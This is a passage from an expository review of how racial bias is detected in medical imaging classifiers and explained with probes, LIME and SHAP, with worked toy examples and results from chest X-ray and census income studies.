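| OASIS-3 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ADNI | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| HCP | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| All three together | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another, classifiers that used anatomy scored between 0.82 and 0.99, while those that used contrast scored 0.50 in three of the six pairings. The signal in contrast is therefore weaker and mostly specific to one dataset. Anatomy and contrast were not fully separated, since the scanner and protocol could still be identified from the anatomy images 42.5% of the time, against 6.7% by chance. ADNI also had only 84 Black participants. Even so, the transfer between datasets is good evidence that most of the signal about race in brain MRI comes from anatomy. That makes the signal harder to remove, because standardizing scanners would leave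 it in place and erasing anatomical variation could also erase signs of disease.

### Encoded does not mean used

Networks trained to recognize race are an artificial case. Hospitals use networks that recognize disease, so the practical question is whether race affects those networks' output. A model encodes race if someone can read race from its internal features, and it uses race if race affects its output.

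A network trained to detect disease can reduce its average error by using race if the disease is more common in one racial group than in another. In the MIMIC-CXR sample used in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023), 27% of white patients' X-rays showed pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), compared with 16% of Black patients' X-rays. The odds of effusion were thus 0.27/0.73 = 0.37 for white patients and 0.16/0.84 = 0.19 for Black patients, about half as high. If the signs of effusion look the same in both groups, and the right estimate for a white patient with an ambiguous X-ray is 50%, then the estimate that best fits the data for a Black patient with an identical X-ray is about 34%. A network that can recognize race can therefore fit the data better by giving Black patients lower scores, but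 it would then miss more of those who have effusion. Race would be a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but should play no part in the task.

Whether a network does this is a separate question. Glocker and colleagues illustrate it with a network that sorts objects by colour. They ask whether shape also plays a part, and describe three scenarios.

- In scenario A, colour and shape depend on different features. The features that the network uses for colour contain nothing about shape, so shape cannot affect the result.
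- In scenario B, both tasks draw on the same features but combine them differently. An analyst can recover shape from the features, but shape is irrelevant to the network's decisions about colour.
- In scenario C, colour and shape go together so closely that a network cannot sort by one without also sorting by the other.

Scenario B is the surprising one, and a simple example illustrates it. Let D be +1 for a patient with a disease and −1 for one without it, and let R represent race, with +1 for group A and −1 for group B. A network turns each scan into two features, x₁ = (D + R)/2 and x₂ = (D − R)/2. Model 1 outputs x₁ + x₂ = D, which does not depend on race. Model 2 gives x₂ half the weight, so it outputs x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 0.75D + 0.25R. In both models, an analyst can recover race perfectly from the features, since x₁ − x₂ = R.

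| Patient | x₁ | x₂ | Model 1 | Model 2 | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, group A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sick, group B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Healthy, group A | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Healthy, group B | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Both models encode race equally, but only Model 2 uses it in its scores. If a hospital treats any score of 0.75 or more as a sign of disease, Model 1 detects every sick patient, while Model 2 misses every one in group B.

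### What a probe can establish

A probe is a small model trained on another model's internal features to test what they encode. To probe a chest X-ray network for race, an analyst goes through these steps:

1. Train the network to detect diseases in the usual way.
2. Freeze it, so that nothing in it can change any further.
3. Remove its last layer, which weighs the features and produces the disease scores.
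4. Run X-rays through what remains and record the features. In DenseNet-121, a common design, there are 1,024 numbers for each image.
5. Train a new last layer to predict the patients' race from those numbers.
6. Measure its AUC on patients whose images played no part in the training.

Banerjee and colleagues did this with a disease network trained on MIMIC-CXR and obtained AUCs of 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for white patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. They concluded that such networks are likely to learn cues to race and use them in their decisions.

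Glocker and colleagues showed why the second half of that conclusion does not follow. They ran the same probe on features that four different networks extracted from CheXpert images. One network was trained to detect disease using images from all patients, and another using images from white patients only. A third was trained only on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. The fourth was untrained, with random weights.

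| Network under the probe | AUC, white | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe scored as well on the network trained on everyday photographs as on the disease networks, even though the photograph network cannot have learned to use race in diagnosing disease. Similarly, in the mammogram study, race classifiers built on networks that estimate breast density scored between 0.79 and 0.83, whether or not the networks' training data included more than one race.

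A probe learns its own weights for the features and ignores the weights that produce the diagnosis, so it would return the same perfect score for Model 1 and Model 2. Glocker and colleagues compare it to a medical test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. A failed probe would be reassuring, but a successful one is consistent with both scenario B and scenario C. A higher score doesn't make scenario C any more likely.

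Glocker and colleagues also examined whether the directions in which the features vary most with disease also vary with race. They saw no obvious pattern in their CheXpert disease network, though statistical tests showed some association between race and the disease scores. They then resampled the test patients so that the racial groups matched in size, age and rate of disease. After resampling, Black patients' false positive rate for the label "no finding" (a healthy X-ray) fell from 23% to 20%, the same as everyone else's, so much of that gap came from differences between the patients. For effusion, the network still detected 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in white patients. They found no strong evidence that the network used race, but they warn that visual inspection can miss weak effects.

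In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), the same researchers applied this inspection to a ready-made network that others had trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, with more worrying results. They compared groups by race and sex along the directions most related to disease and found significant differences in ten of 12 comparisons, against four of 12 for their own network. Classifiers built on the ready-made network were also 10.7% to 11.6% worse at detecting effusion in Black patients than their average across all groups. Here race and disease overlap in the features and performance is unequal, which fits scenario C but doesn't show that race causes the errors.

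### Whether error gaps follow the encoding

If networks use the race they encode, those that encode more of it should tend to have larger error gaps. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction by training 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex with race), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. They measured encoding with a probe. For effusion, the error gap was the difference between Black and white patients in the share of cases the network missed.

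Across the networks for effusion, how well the probe predicted race correlated with the size of the gap (R = 0.71), so encoding accounts for about half of the variation in the gap (0.71² ≈ 0.50). For "no finding", the correlation was 0.82 for age and 0.81 for sex and race together. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a network trained on images and text both underdiagnosed Black patients and encoded far more information about race than radiologists could extract.

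Yang and colleagues take their results as confirmation that medical imaging networks use demographic shortcuts, though they acknowledge that a network may encode an attribute without using it. The correlation between encoding and the gap makes it more likely that the networks use the attribute, but there are other possible explanations. The networks also differed in their training methods and settings, and a setting that makes a network encode more of everything might also widen the gap for an unrelated reason.

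Other results from Yang and colleagues strengthen the case. Some of the training methods penalize a network for encoding the attribute or give more weight to the group on which it performs worst. These methods narrowed the gaps between groups within the same hospital with little loss of AUC, but the benefit often didn't extend to other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair elsewhere. Choosing the network that encoded the attribute least gave smaller gaps at other hospitals, on average, than choosing the network with the smallest gap at the original hospital.

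Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models, built on nine image networks, at two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. But when the same threshold was used for everyone, false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at the Boston hospital and 54 at Stanford. The median gap was 12 extra false alarms per 100 healthy X-rays in Boston and 6 at Stanford. Results were similar for networks pretrained on racially balanced data, and even for a random network.

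The models rank patients about equally well in every group, but this does not rule out racial bias. Model 2 in the example ranks patients perfectly within each group and still misses every sick patient in group B at a threshold of 0.75. A model that raises or lowers all of a group's scores because of race would produce the pattern that Lotfinia and colleagues found. A model that ignores race would also produce it if healthy patients in one group more often have other conditions that resemble the disease. When the researchers compared patients within the same hospital, view and age band, the racial gap in false alarms remained significant in 88 of the 117 models. This rules out the simplest differences between patients as the explanation, but not all of them.

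A more direct approach is to change the encoding on purpose. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown and colleagues (2023) train versions of a network that encode an attribute to different degrees, from as little as possible to strongly, and use a probe to check that the encoding changed. They then compare the error gaps across the versions that diagnose disease acceptably well. If the gap consistently grows and shrinks with the encoding, the network is taking a shortcut, whereas a gap that stays the same has another cause, such as a real difference in how the disease appears. In the example, removing R from the features would leave Model 1 unchanged and close the gap in Model 2.

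This is the best of these tests for separating use from encoding, because it changes how strongly the network encodes race, while a probe only measures the encoding. However, an auditor has to retrain the network many times, which is impossible with a finished commercial product, and the result applies more to the retrained networks than to the one in use. Weakening the encoding of race may also weaken correlated features, such as signs of age or of a portable X-ray, and a narrower gap could be due to those.

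Recent software combines many tests in the hope that their errors will cancel. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) released *ShortKit-ML* in April 2026 with more than 20 methods, and evaluated 13 that need only a model's features and some labels. On artificial data that contained no shortcut, three of the methods reported one every time. Requiring at least seven of the 12 methods in that experiment to agree eliminated the false alarms, and the software still detected moderate and strong shortcuts.

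On real chest X-rays, six or seven of the 13 methods flagged race in the CheXpert data, and five did so in MIMIC-CXR. Without the three unreliable methods, the counts fall to three or four of ten in CheXpert and two of ten in MIMIC-CXR. Within each network, the same methods flagged both race and age, which Cajas and colleagues attribute to thresholds too coarse to distinguish the two. The software also has the same problem as probes. It defines a shortcut as information about race that remains in the features once the diagnosis is known, so it should flag Model 1, which ignores race, as readily as Model 2.

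## How LIME and SHAP assign credit to race and to its proxies

LIME and SHAP explain a decision by changing a case's inputs, rerunning the model and recording how the output changes. Unlike a probe, they need no access to a model's internal features, so an outsider can apply them to a finished product. However, the two methods can give different attributions for race on the same decision. Two SHAP analyses of that decision can also differ, because the name covers at least two calculations.

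The postcode example is small enough to work out by hand. As before, the two groups are the same size, and the bank refuses everyone with z = 1, which is 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0, a gap of 80 points. If 1 means refusal and 0 means approval, the model's output is z. Suppose the table includes a race column that the model ignores, and we want to explain why an applicant with a = 1 and z = 1 was refused.

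### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It approximates the classifier, near one case, with a linear model that a person can read:

1. Represent the case as a list of ones, one for each input. In a table, a 1 means that the input keeps its original value or stays in the same range, and a 0 means that it changes.
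2. Create many variants of the case by switching some of the ones to zeros.
3. Run the classifier on each variant and record the output.
4. Weight each variant by how close it is to the original case.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, using at most K inputs.
6. Report the coefficients as attributions.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that solves

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

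where f is the classifier, x is the case, G is the set of permitted simple models and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. L is the error of g on the variants. If u is a variant and u′ is its list of ones and zeros, then

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(u) × [f(u) − g(u′)]², with π(u) = exp(−D(x, u)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the variant and the original case, and σ controls how quickly a variant's weight falls with distance.

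The refused applicant has four possible variants. The output is 1 when the postcode stays the same and 0 when it changes, whatever happens to race. A linear model with a weight of 1 on postcode and 0 on race matches all four outputs exactly, so the closeness weights make no difference. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that, in general, inputs a model does not use get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. LIME's explanation is therefore correct that this model does not depend directly on race, but it does not reveal the 80-point gap.

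LIME is less reliable when inputs interact. The race rule described earlier refuses a Black applicant who wants a small loan. Changing either the applicant's race or the loan size produces an approval, but changing both produces another refusal. If all four cases, including the original, count equally, the best linear fit gives race and loan size coefficients of zero, because changing either one turns a refusal into an approval when the other is unchanged and does the reverse when the other is changed. If each change halves a case's weight, the coefficient for keeping the applicant's race is −1/3, and it approaches −1 as the weights concentrate on the original case. The choice of σ, which sets these weights, can therefore determine whether race appears in the explanation.

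Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the case being explained. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and showing the result to the user. This would reveal the failure here, because with equal weights the linear model fits no better than a constant.

Limiting an explanation to K inputs can also hide a model's reliance on proxies for race. If the model relies equally on ten weak proxies, a list of five leaves out half of them.

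### The Shapley formula

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the earnings are the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. With n inputs in a set N, the attribution for input i is

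φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a set of inputs that excludes i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is the change in the expected output when i becomes known as well. The result is the average change when i is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time.

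The attributions always add up to the difference between this output and the average. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy, and prove that only one additive method has this property together with two others. The first is that missing inputs get no credit. The second, consistency, is that an input's attribution cannot fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The proof makes SHAP look less arbitrary than LIME, but the formula does not specify how to calculate v(S), and the credit race receives depends on that calculation.

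With 20 inputs there are more than a million possible sets, so software usually estimates the values. Kernel SHAP does so with LIME's weighted regression, after replacing the closeness weights with

π(u′) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where k is the number of inputs the variant keeps, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. With four inputs, variants that keep one or three get a weight of 0.25 and those that keep two get 0.125. A variant that changes almost everything therefore counts as much as one that changes almost nothing, whereas LIME gives more weight to variants near the case. For the Black applicant refused under the race rule, SHAP gives race and loan size −0.25 each, which together explain the drop from the average approval rate of 50% to zero. SHAP finds the dependence on race without anyone having to choose σ.

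### Two ways to fill in a missing input

Most classifiers cannot run with an input missing, so to calculate v(S) the analyst has to fill in values for the inputs outside S. One way is to draw them from the data without regard to the known inputs, which gives the interventional version of SHAP:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The other is to draw them from people who share the known values, which gives the conditional version:

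v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The refused applicant's race and postcode can be revealed in either order. Before either is revealed, the expected output is 0.5, because half of all applicants are refused.

In interventional SHAP, setting race to the applicant's value leaves the average output at 0.5, because the model ignores race and postcode is still drawn from the whole population. Setting postcode to the applicant's value raises the average output to 1, whether this happens before or after race is set. Race therefore gets a credit of 0 and postcode gets 0.5.

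In the conditional version, learning that the applicant belongs to group 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, because 90% of the group has z = 1. When race comes first, it adds 0.4 and postcode adds the remaining 0.1. When postcode comes first, it adds 0.5 and race adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2 for race and (0.1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.3 for postcode.

If the bank instead refuses everyone in group 1 and ignores postcode, the same calculation with race and postcode swapped gives the last two rows of the table.

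| Model | Version of SHAP | Race | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses by postcode | Interventional | 0 | 0.5 |
| Refuses by postcode | Conditional | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Refuses by race | Interventional | 0.5 | 0 |
| Refuses by race | Conditional | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The interventional version identifies the input each model uses, so it assigns race zero credit in the postcode model. A reader could easily take this to mean that race has nothing to do with the bank's decisions. The conditional version shows that race is involved in both cases, but its explanations of the two models look much alike, even though only one model depends directly on race.

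The problem gets worse as the proxy gets stronger. If z = 1 for a share q of group 1 and a share 1 − q of group 0, the conditional attributions for the postcode model are (q − 0.5)/2 for race and 0.75 − q/2 for postcode. At q = 0.5, postcode is no longer a proxy, and race gets zero. At q = 1, both get 0.25, and the explanation would be the same if the model used race instead of postcode.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP as the conditional version but estimated it by assuming that the inputs are independent, which in practice produces the interventional version. Many people who use the software therefore get values that don't match the original definition. For models built from decision trees, *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) reports that the software uses the interventional version by default whenever the analyst supplies reference data. The current SHAP documentation also lists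 an option that follows the paths through the trees. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) classifies that algorithm as conditional, but notes that it cannot credit inputs that the trees do not use. It would therefore give race a zero for the postcode model too.

If the developer has deleted the race column, an ordinary SHAP explanation has no entry for race, but the conditional version lets an analyst add one. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, did this with body mass index in a health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Body mass index got no credit in the interventional version, but it did in the conditional version because it is correlated with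 the inputs the model used. They suggest using the same technique to check whether a model implicitly depends on a sensitive attribute its developer excluded, though they add that a simpler correlation analysis can also identify proxies.

Interventional attributions also depend on the reference group. In the postcode model, the attribution for postcode is the applicant's z minus the average z in the reference group. It is 0.5 if the reference group is all applicants, 0.9 if it is group 0 and only 0.1 if it is group 1. An applicant compared only with other members of group 1 would learn that postcode hardly mattered. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) lists the random choice of reference rows as one reason SHAP gives different explanations for the same decision. With 100 random rows, the 0.5 would typically be off by about 0.05, too little to change the conclusion.

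### Dividing an outcome gap among the inputs

A single interventional explanation does not show the gap between groups, but an auditor can recover it by averaging attributions within each group. In the postcode model, each person's attribution for postcode is z − 0.5. The average is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 in group 1 and 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 in group 0. The difference is 0.8, which is the whole gap, and all of it is attributed to postcode.

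| Model | Version of SHAP | Difference on race | Difference on postcode | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses by postcode | Interventional | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Refuses by postcode | Conditional | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Refuses by race | Interventional | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Refuses by race | Conditional | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.0 |

Each row must add up to the gap between the groups, because a person's attributions sum to that person's output minus the overall average, and the overall average cancels when the auditor subtracts one group from the other. Comparing refusal rates would give the auditor the same total, so the explanations add only the division of that total among the inputs. For a linear model, each input's interventional share is its weight times the difference between the groups' averages on that input.

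*Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) builds this into the Shapley formula. It multiplies the model's output by (−1)^a / p(a), where p(a) is the share of people in group a. The multiplier is positive for group 0 and negative for group 1, so the average of the multiplied output over everyone is group 0's average output minus group 1's. The multiplier depends on the person's real group and stays fixed while the inputs change, so each input's value is its mean interventional attribution in group 0 minus its mean in group 1. For the postcode model, this gives 0 for race and −0.8 for postcode, which is negative because group 1 gets more refusals. The method also works for other fairness measures, including equalized odds.

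Begley and colleagues tested it on census data, with sex as the protected attribute. They retrained an income model so that its output no longer depended directly on sex. The attribution for sex fell to zero, but the gap only fell from 0.193 to 0.184, because the model relied more on the marital status and relationship features. They argue that unfairness cannot disappear from such explanations, because the attributions must add up to the gap. This is true of demographic parity, but the total gap is what reveals the unfairness, and an auditor can measure it directly.

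This method also cannot find bias that leaves no gap. Under the race rule, Black applicants' attributions for race are −0.25 for small loans and +0.25 for large ones, and these cancel in the group average.

The method is more useful when two inputs have opposite effects. SHAP's guide *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated borrowers whose true chance of default does not depend on sex. In one scenario, some of the women's defaults are missing from the training labels, which makes women look safer than they are. The data also understate their job history, which makes them look riskier. The errors roughly cancel, so comparing men's and women's average scores would miss both, but the attributions show a large difference between the sexes in each direction.

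The same simulation reproduces the induced discrimination described earlier. No gap appeared when only the labels were biased and no input was correlated with sex. Adding a shopping score correlated with sex produced a gap, which SHAP assigned to that score. When sex itself was added, that share of the gap moved from the shopping score to sex, while the share due to job history stayed where it was. The guide suggests adding the protected attribute to tell biased labels from biased inputs. This works in the simulation because men and women are equally likely to default, which an auditor of real data cannot assume. The guide also warns that SHAP cannot determine whether a difference in recorded income is real or an error.

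These methods also require running the model on altered inputs, which is impossible when the model is unavailable or a person makes the final decision. Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover (2022), in *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory*, propose measuring how much information about the protected attribute each input shares with the decision. In their example, each applicant's scores in two courses are identical, but admission depends only on the first. An interventional measure assigns the whole disparity to the first course, while a measure based only on observed data cannot distinguish between the two courses. They therefore call the result an input's "potential" contribution.

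### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about which version of SHAP is correct. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version. They distinguish between a person's real attributes and the values entered into the model. Race and postcode are related in the world for complicated reasons, but an analyst can change one input and leave the other alone. They argue that the missing values should not depend on the known ones, because the question is what causes the model's output. They point out that a non-zero conditional attribution does not show that the model uses an input, and they oppose attempts to "improve" SHAP by making it match its original definition more closely.

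*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes the case for the conditional version. Suppose the other columns in a table determine race exactly. A developer could then replace the race input with a calculation from those columns, and every real applicant would get the same decision. The interventional attribution for race would fall to zero, but the conditional attributions would not change, because they depend only on how the model treats cases that occur in the data.

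Frye and colleagues also object that the interventional version runs the model on impossible cases. A spliced applicant might have a debt-to-income ratio that contradicts the debt and income in the same row. The training data contains no such case, so the model's output could be almost anything. They tested this on artificial data, using a model that detected outliers with 100% accuracy. The interventional version ranked the wrong inputs highest in about a quarter of explanations when the data had little noise, and in two-thirds when it had the most. The conditional version made far fewer errors. This is a hard test for the interventional version, because the outliers broke the usual correlations between inputs, and interventional sampling breaks them too.

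Chen and colleagues think people should use the interventional version of SHAP to learn how a particular model works, because its attributions are "true to the model", and the conditional version to study the process that produced the data, because its attributions are "true to the data".

They illustrate this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and set each applicant's inputs to their averages, starting with the ones SHAP ranked highest. Predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This was inevitable because the model was linear on the scale they measured, and in a linear model the interventional attribution is exactly the change from setting an input to its average. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional version found more of the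 40. That result is more informative, but an auditor looking for racial bias is usually investigating a particular model rather than a process in nature.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22". The interventional version relies on unrealistic cases, while the conditional version requires an estimate of how every set of inputs relates to the rest. The conditional results also depend on which columns the analyst includes. If the postcode example gains a column that always matches race, the model and its decisions stay the same, but the attributions for the refused applicant change:

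| Columns in the explanation | Race | Copy of race | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and postcode | 0.20 | – | 0.30 |
| Race, its copy and postcode | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The combined credit for race and its copy has risen from 0.20 to 0.27, but an auditor who looked only at the race column would conclude that the role of race had fallen by a third. The interventional attributions are still zero for race and 0.5 for postcode.

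Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposed solution, Asymmetric Shapley Values, which reveals causes before their effects. If race comes before postcode in every order, the refused applicant's attributions are 0.4 for race and 0.1 for postcode. The difference between the groups' average attributions is 0.8 for race and zero for postcode. With any model, the difference for race would equal the outcome gap, because when race always comes first, its attribution is the group's average output minus the overall average. The method therefore draws attention to race but doesn't show how the model produced the gap.

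For racial bias, the interventional version is the better guide to which inputs a model uses, provided that the altered cases are plausible. It measures direct dependence on race, and an auditor can report the outcome gap separately. The conditional attribution for race mixes direct dependence with the influence of other inputs associated with race. If income differed between groups, this attribution could be far from zero even for a model that used only income.

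Reporting both versions partly solves the problem. For the postcode model, the interventional value of zero shows that the model does not use race, and the conditional value of 0.2 shows that its decisions are still related to race. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) develops a way to combine the two by separating the effect of the model from the effect of dependence between inputs. An explanation should at least identify the version it uses. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), how to fill in missing inputs is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley-based method.

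### The impossibility theorem

Even when everyone agrees on the version, an attribution may not show how a model behaves near a particular case. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a general limit on what anyone can infer from an attribution.

Suppose a model receives the percentage of Black residents in an applicant's neighbourhood, and that applicants are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Model A ignores this input and gives everyone a 50% chance of refusal. In Model B, the chance of refusal equals the percentage. For an applicant from a neighbourhood that is 50% Black, both models give a 50% chance of refusal, which is also each model's average output. SHAP therefore assigns the input zero credit in both models. But moving the applicant to a neighbourhood that is 60% Black would raise the chance of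 refusal by 10 points in Model B and not at all in Model A.

This example relies on an applicant who is exactly average. The theorem shows that the same confusion can arise for any applicant if three assumptions hold:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the output minus its average over the reference data. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each attribution depends only on that input's own function.
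- The input varies continuously around the case, and some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood that the analyst is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way inside that neighbourhood and follow straight lines outside it. Moderately large neural networks satisfy this.

An analyst sees the attribution and has to decide between two possible behaviours near the case, such as "the output stays flat" and "the output rises". Specificity is the chance of recognizing the first behaviour when it is the true one, and sensitivity is the chance of recognizing the second, each taken for the model on which the analyst does worst. The theorem states that for any rule based only on the attribution,

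specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No rule can guarantee a better trade-off than a coin flip, which achieves 0.5 on both measures. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the case fixed and changes it elsewhere. This can shift the average output, and with it the attribution, to any desired value. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near an applicant and still have the same attribution.

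The theorem rules out a guarantee but does not show that attributions are usually wrong. To find out how often they mislead, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every test of whether the output was sensitive to an input or which way the output would move. LIME and simple gradients, which measure the slope of the output at the case being explained, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method performed close to guessing on images.

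Several situations fall outside the theorem. If the analyst knows that the model is linear, a feature's interventional SHAP attribution is its weight times its distance from its average, so the attribution reveals the weight unless that distance is zero. A gradient correctly describes the effect of sufficiently small changes to the input. LIME is not both complete and linear, so the theorem does not apply to it, though this does not make it reliable. The proof covers only the interventional version of SHAP; Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but have not proved it.

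The theorem is also more relevant to a user with one explanation than to an auditor with many. In the neighbourhood example, the attributions for applicants from different neighbourhoods would all be zero under Model A but rise steadily under Model B, so an auditor who plotted them could tell the models apart.

A race column with two values is not continuous, so the theorem does not cover it, but SHAP can fail there too. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an input can matter to a prediction and get an attribution of zero, while one that does not matter gets credit. Suppose half of the applicants are Black, half of each group wants a small loan, and a model gives these chances of refusal:

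| | Small loan | Large loan |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicant | 60% | 30% |
| White applicant | 50% | 60% |

The average chance of refusal is 50%, but a Black applicant who wants a small loan has a 60% chance. If race is revealed first, the expected chance drops from 50% to 45%, the average for Black applicants. If loan size is revealed first, the expected chance rises to 55%, and revealing race then raises it to 60%. SHAP averages the two changes from revealing race, −5 and +5 points, so it gives race zero credit and assigns the entire 10-point difference from the average to loan size. Both versions of SHAP give this result because race and loan size are independent. Yet changing the applicant's race to white would lower the chance of refusal by 10 points, so race would decide the outcome if the bank refused everyone above 55%.

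Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs to answer a specific question directly. They prove that, with enough runs, this method can detect whether a model is sensitive to an input as reliably as the analyst wants, as long as the output cannot change too abruptly. The number of runs can be large. For example, detecting a 1% change in output when ten pixels change by 5% takes about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%. If a race column has only two values, one extra run with the value switched is enough to test whether a decision depends directly on that column.

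## What explanations showed on real income, lending and sentencing data

In the worked examples so far, whoever wrote the rule knew whether it used race. Nobody knows this about a complicated model trained on real data, so researchers have instead compared explanations with gaps in outcomes, with the effect of changing the inputs that an explanation names, and with one another.

### Income predictions

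Papanikou and colleagues trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained one on each of three tables from United States census surveys. The first was the Adult dataset, a common benchmark with 48,842 people from 1994. The other two contained 2023 data on 203,278 people in California and 20,970 in Louisiana. The inputs included race, sex, age, education, occupation, marital status and weekly hours. They then compared each model's results for Black and white people.

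The researchers explained the predictions with LIME, SHAP and DiCE. DiCE searches for a counterfactual, a small set of changes to a person's inputs that would flip the prediction. The researchers let it change any input, including race. They applied LIME and SHAP to 100 favourable predictions in each racial group (50 in Louisiana) and DiCE to the same number of unfavourable ones.

The first two columns of the table show the gap in favourable predictions between white and Black people, in percentage points, before and after the researchers removed race and retrained the model. The LIME and SHAP columns show the average attribution to race among white people minus the average among Black people, so a positive number means race helped white people more. The DiCE column shows how much more often, in percentage points, the counterfactuals changed race for Black people than for white people.

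| Dataset | Gap with race | Gap without race | LIME | SHAP | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 9.9 | 10.2 | 0.002 | −0.092 | 66 |
| California | 13.7 | 12.4 | 0.030 | 0.000 | 52 |
| Louisiana | 26.1 | 15.5 | 0.095 | 0.085 | 62 |

(Papanikou and colleagues describe the LIME and SHAP subtraction in the opposite order, but their discussion of the results only makes sense with this one.)

In Louisiana, which has the largest gap, LIME and SHAP both show race favouring white people. In California, the SHAP difference is zero despite a gap of 13.7 points. On Adult, LIME shows almost no difference, while the SHAP difference is about as large as in Louisiana but has the opposite sign, as if race had helped Black people more. Selection could produce this reversal, because the averages cover only favourable predictions, and Black people whose race counted heavily against them were less likely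 to receive one.

Retraining the models without race gives a rough check on these numbers. The gap fell by 10.6 points in Louisiana and 1.3 in California, and rose by 0.3 on Adult, a negligible change given a standard error of about 1.6 points for the Adult gap. LIME's differences follow the same pattern. SHAP's come in the same order, but retraining produced no change on Adult comparable to SHAP's large negative value there. The check is rough because a retrained model can use proxies for race, in which case the fall in the gap understates how much the original model depended on race directly. The explanations of the retrained models did show influence moving to correlated inputs.

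The effect of removing race also depends on which gap is measured. In Louisiana, removing race reduced the gap in true positive rates from 20.7 points to 4.1, a difference that was no longer statistically significant, but most of the gap in favourable predictions remained. Accuracy fell by about one point.

DiCE points to race most consistently, but a counterfactual may change race together with several other inputs, so the appearance of race in a counterfactual does not mean that changing race alone would have flipped the prediction. Papanikou and colleagues also measured how far each person was from their counterfactual. Among people with unfavourable predictions, the average distance was greater for Black people in all three datasets, for example 5.18 against 3.98 in Louisiana. This partly repeats the earlier result, because changing race itself adds to the distance.

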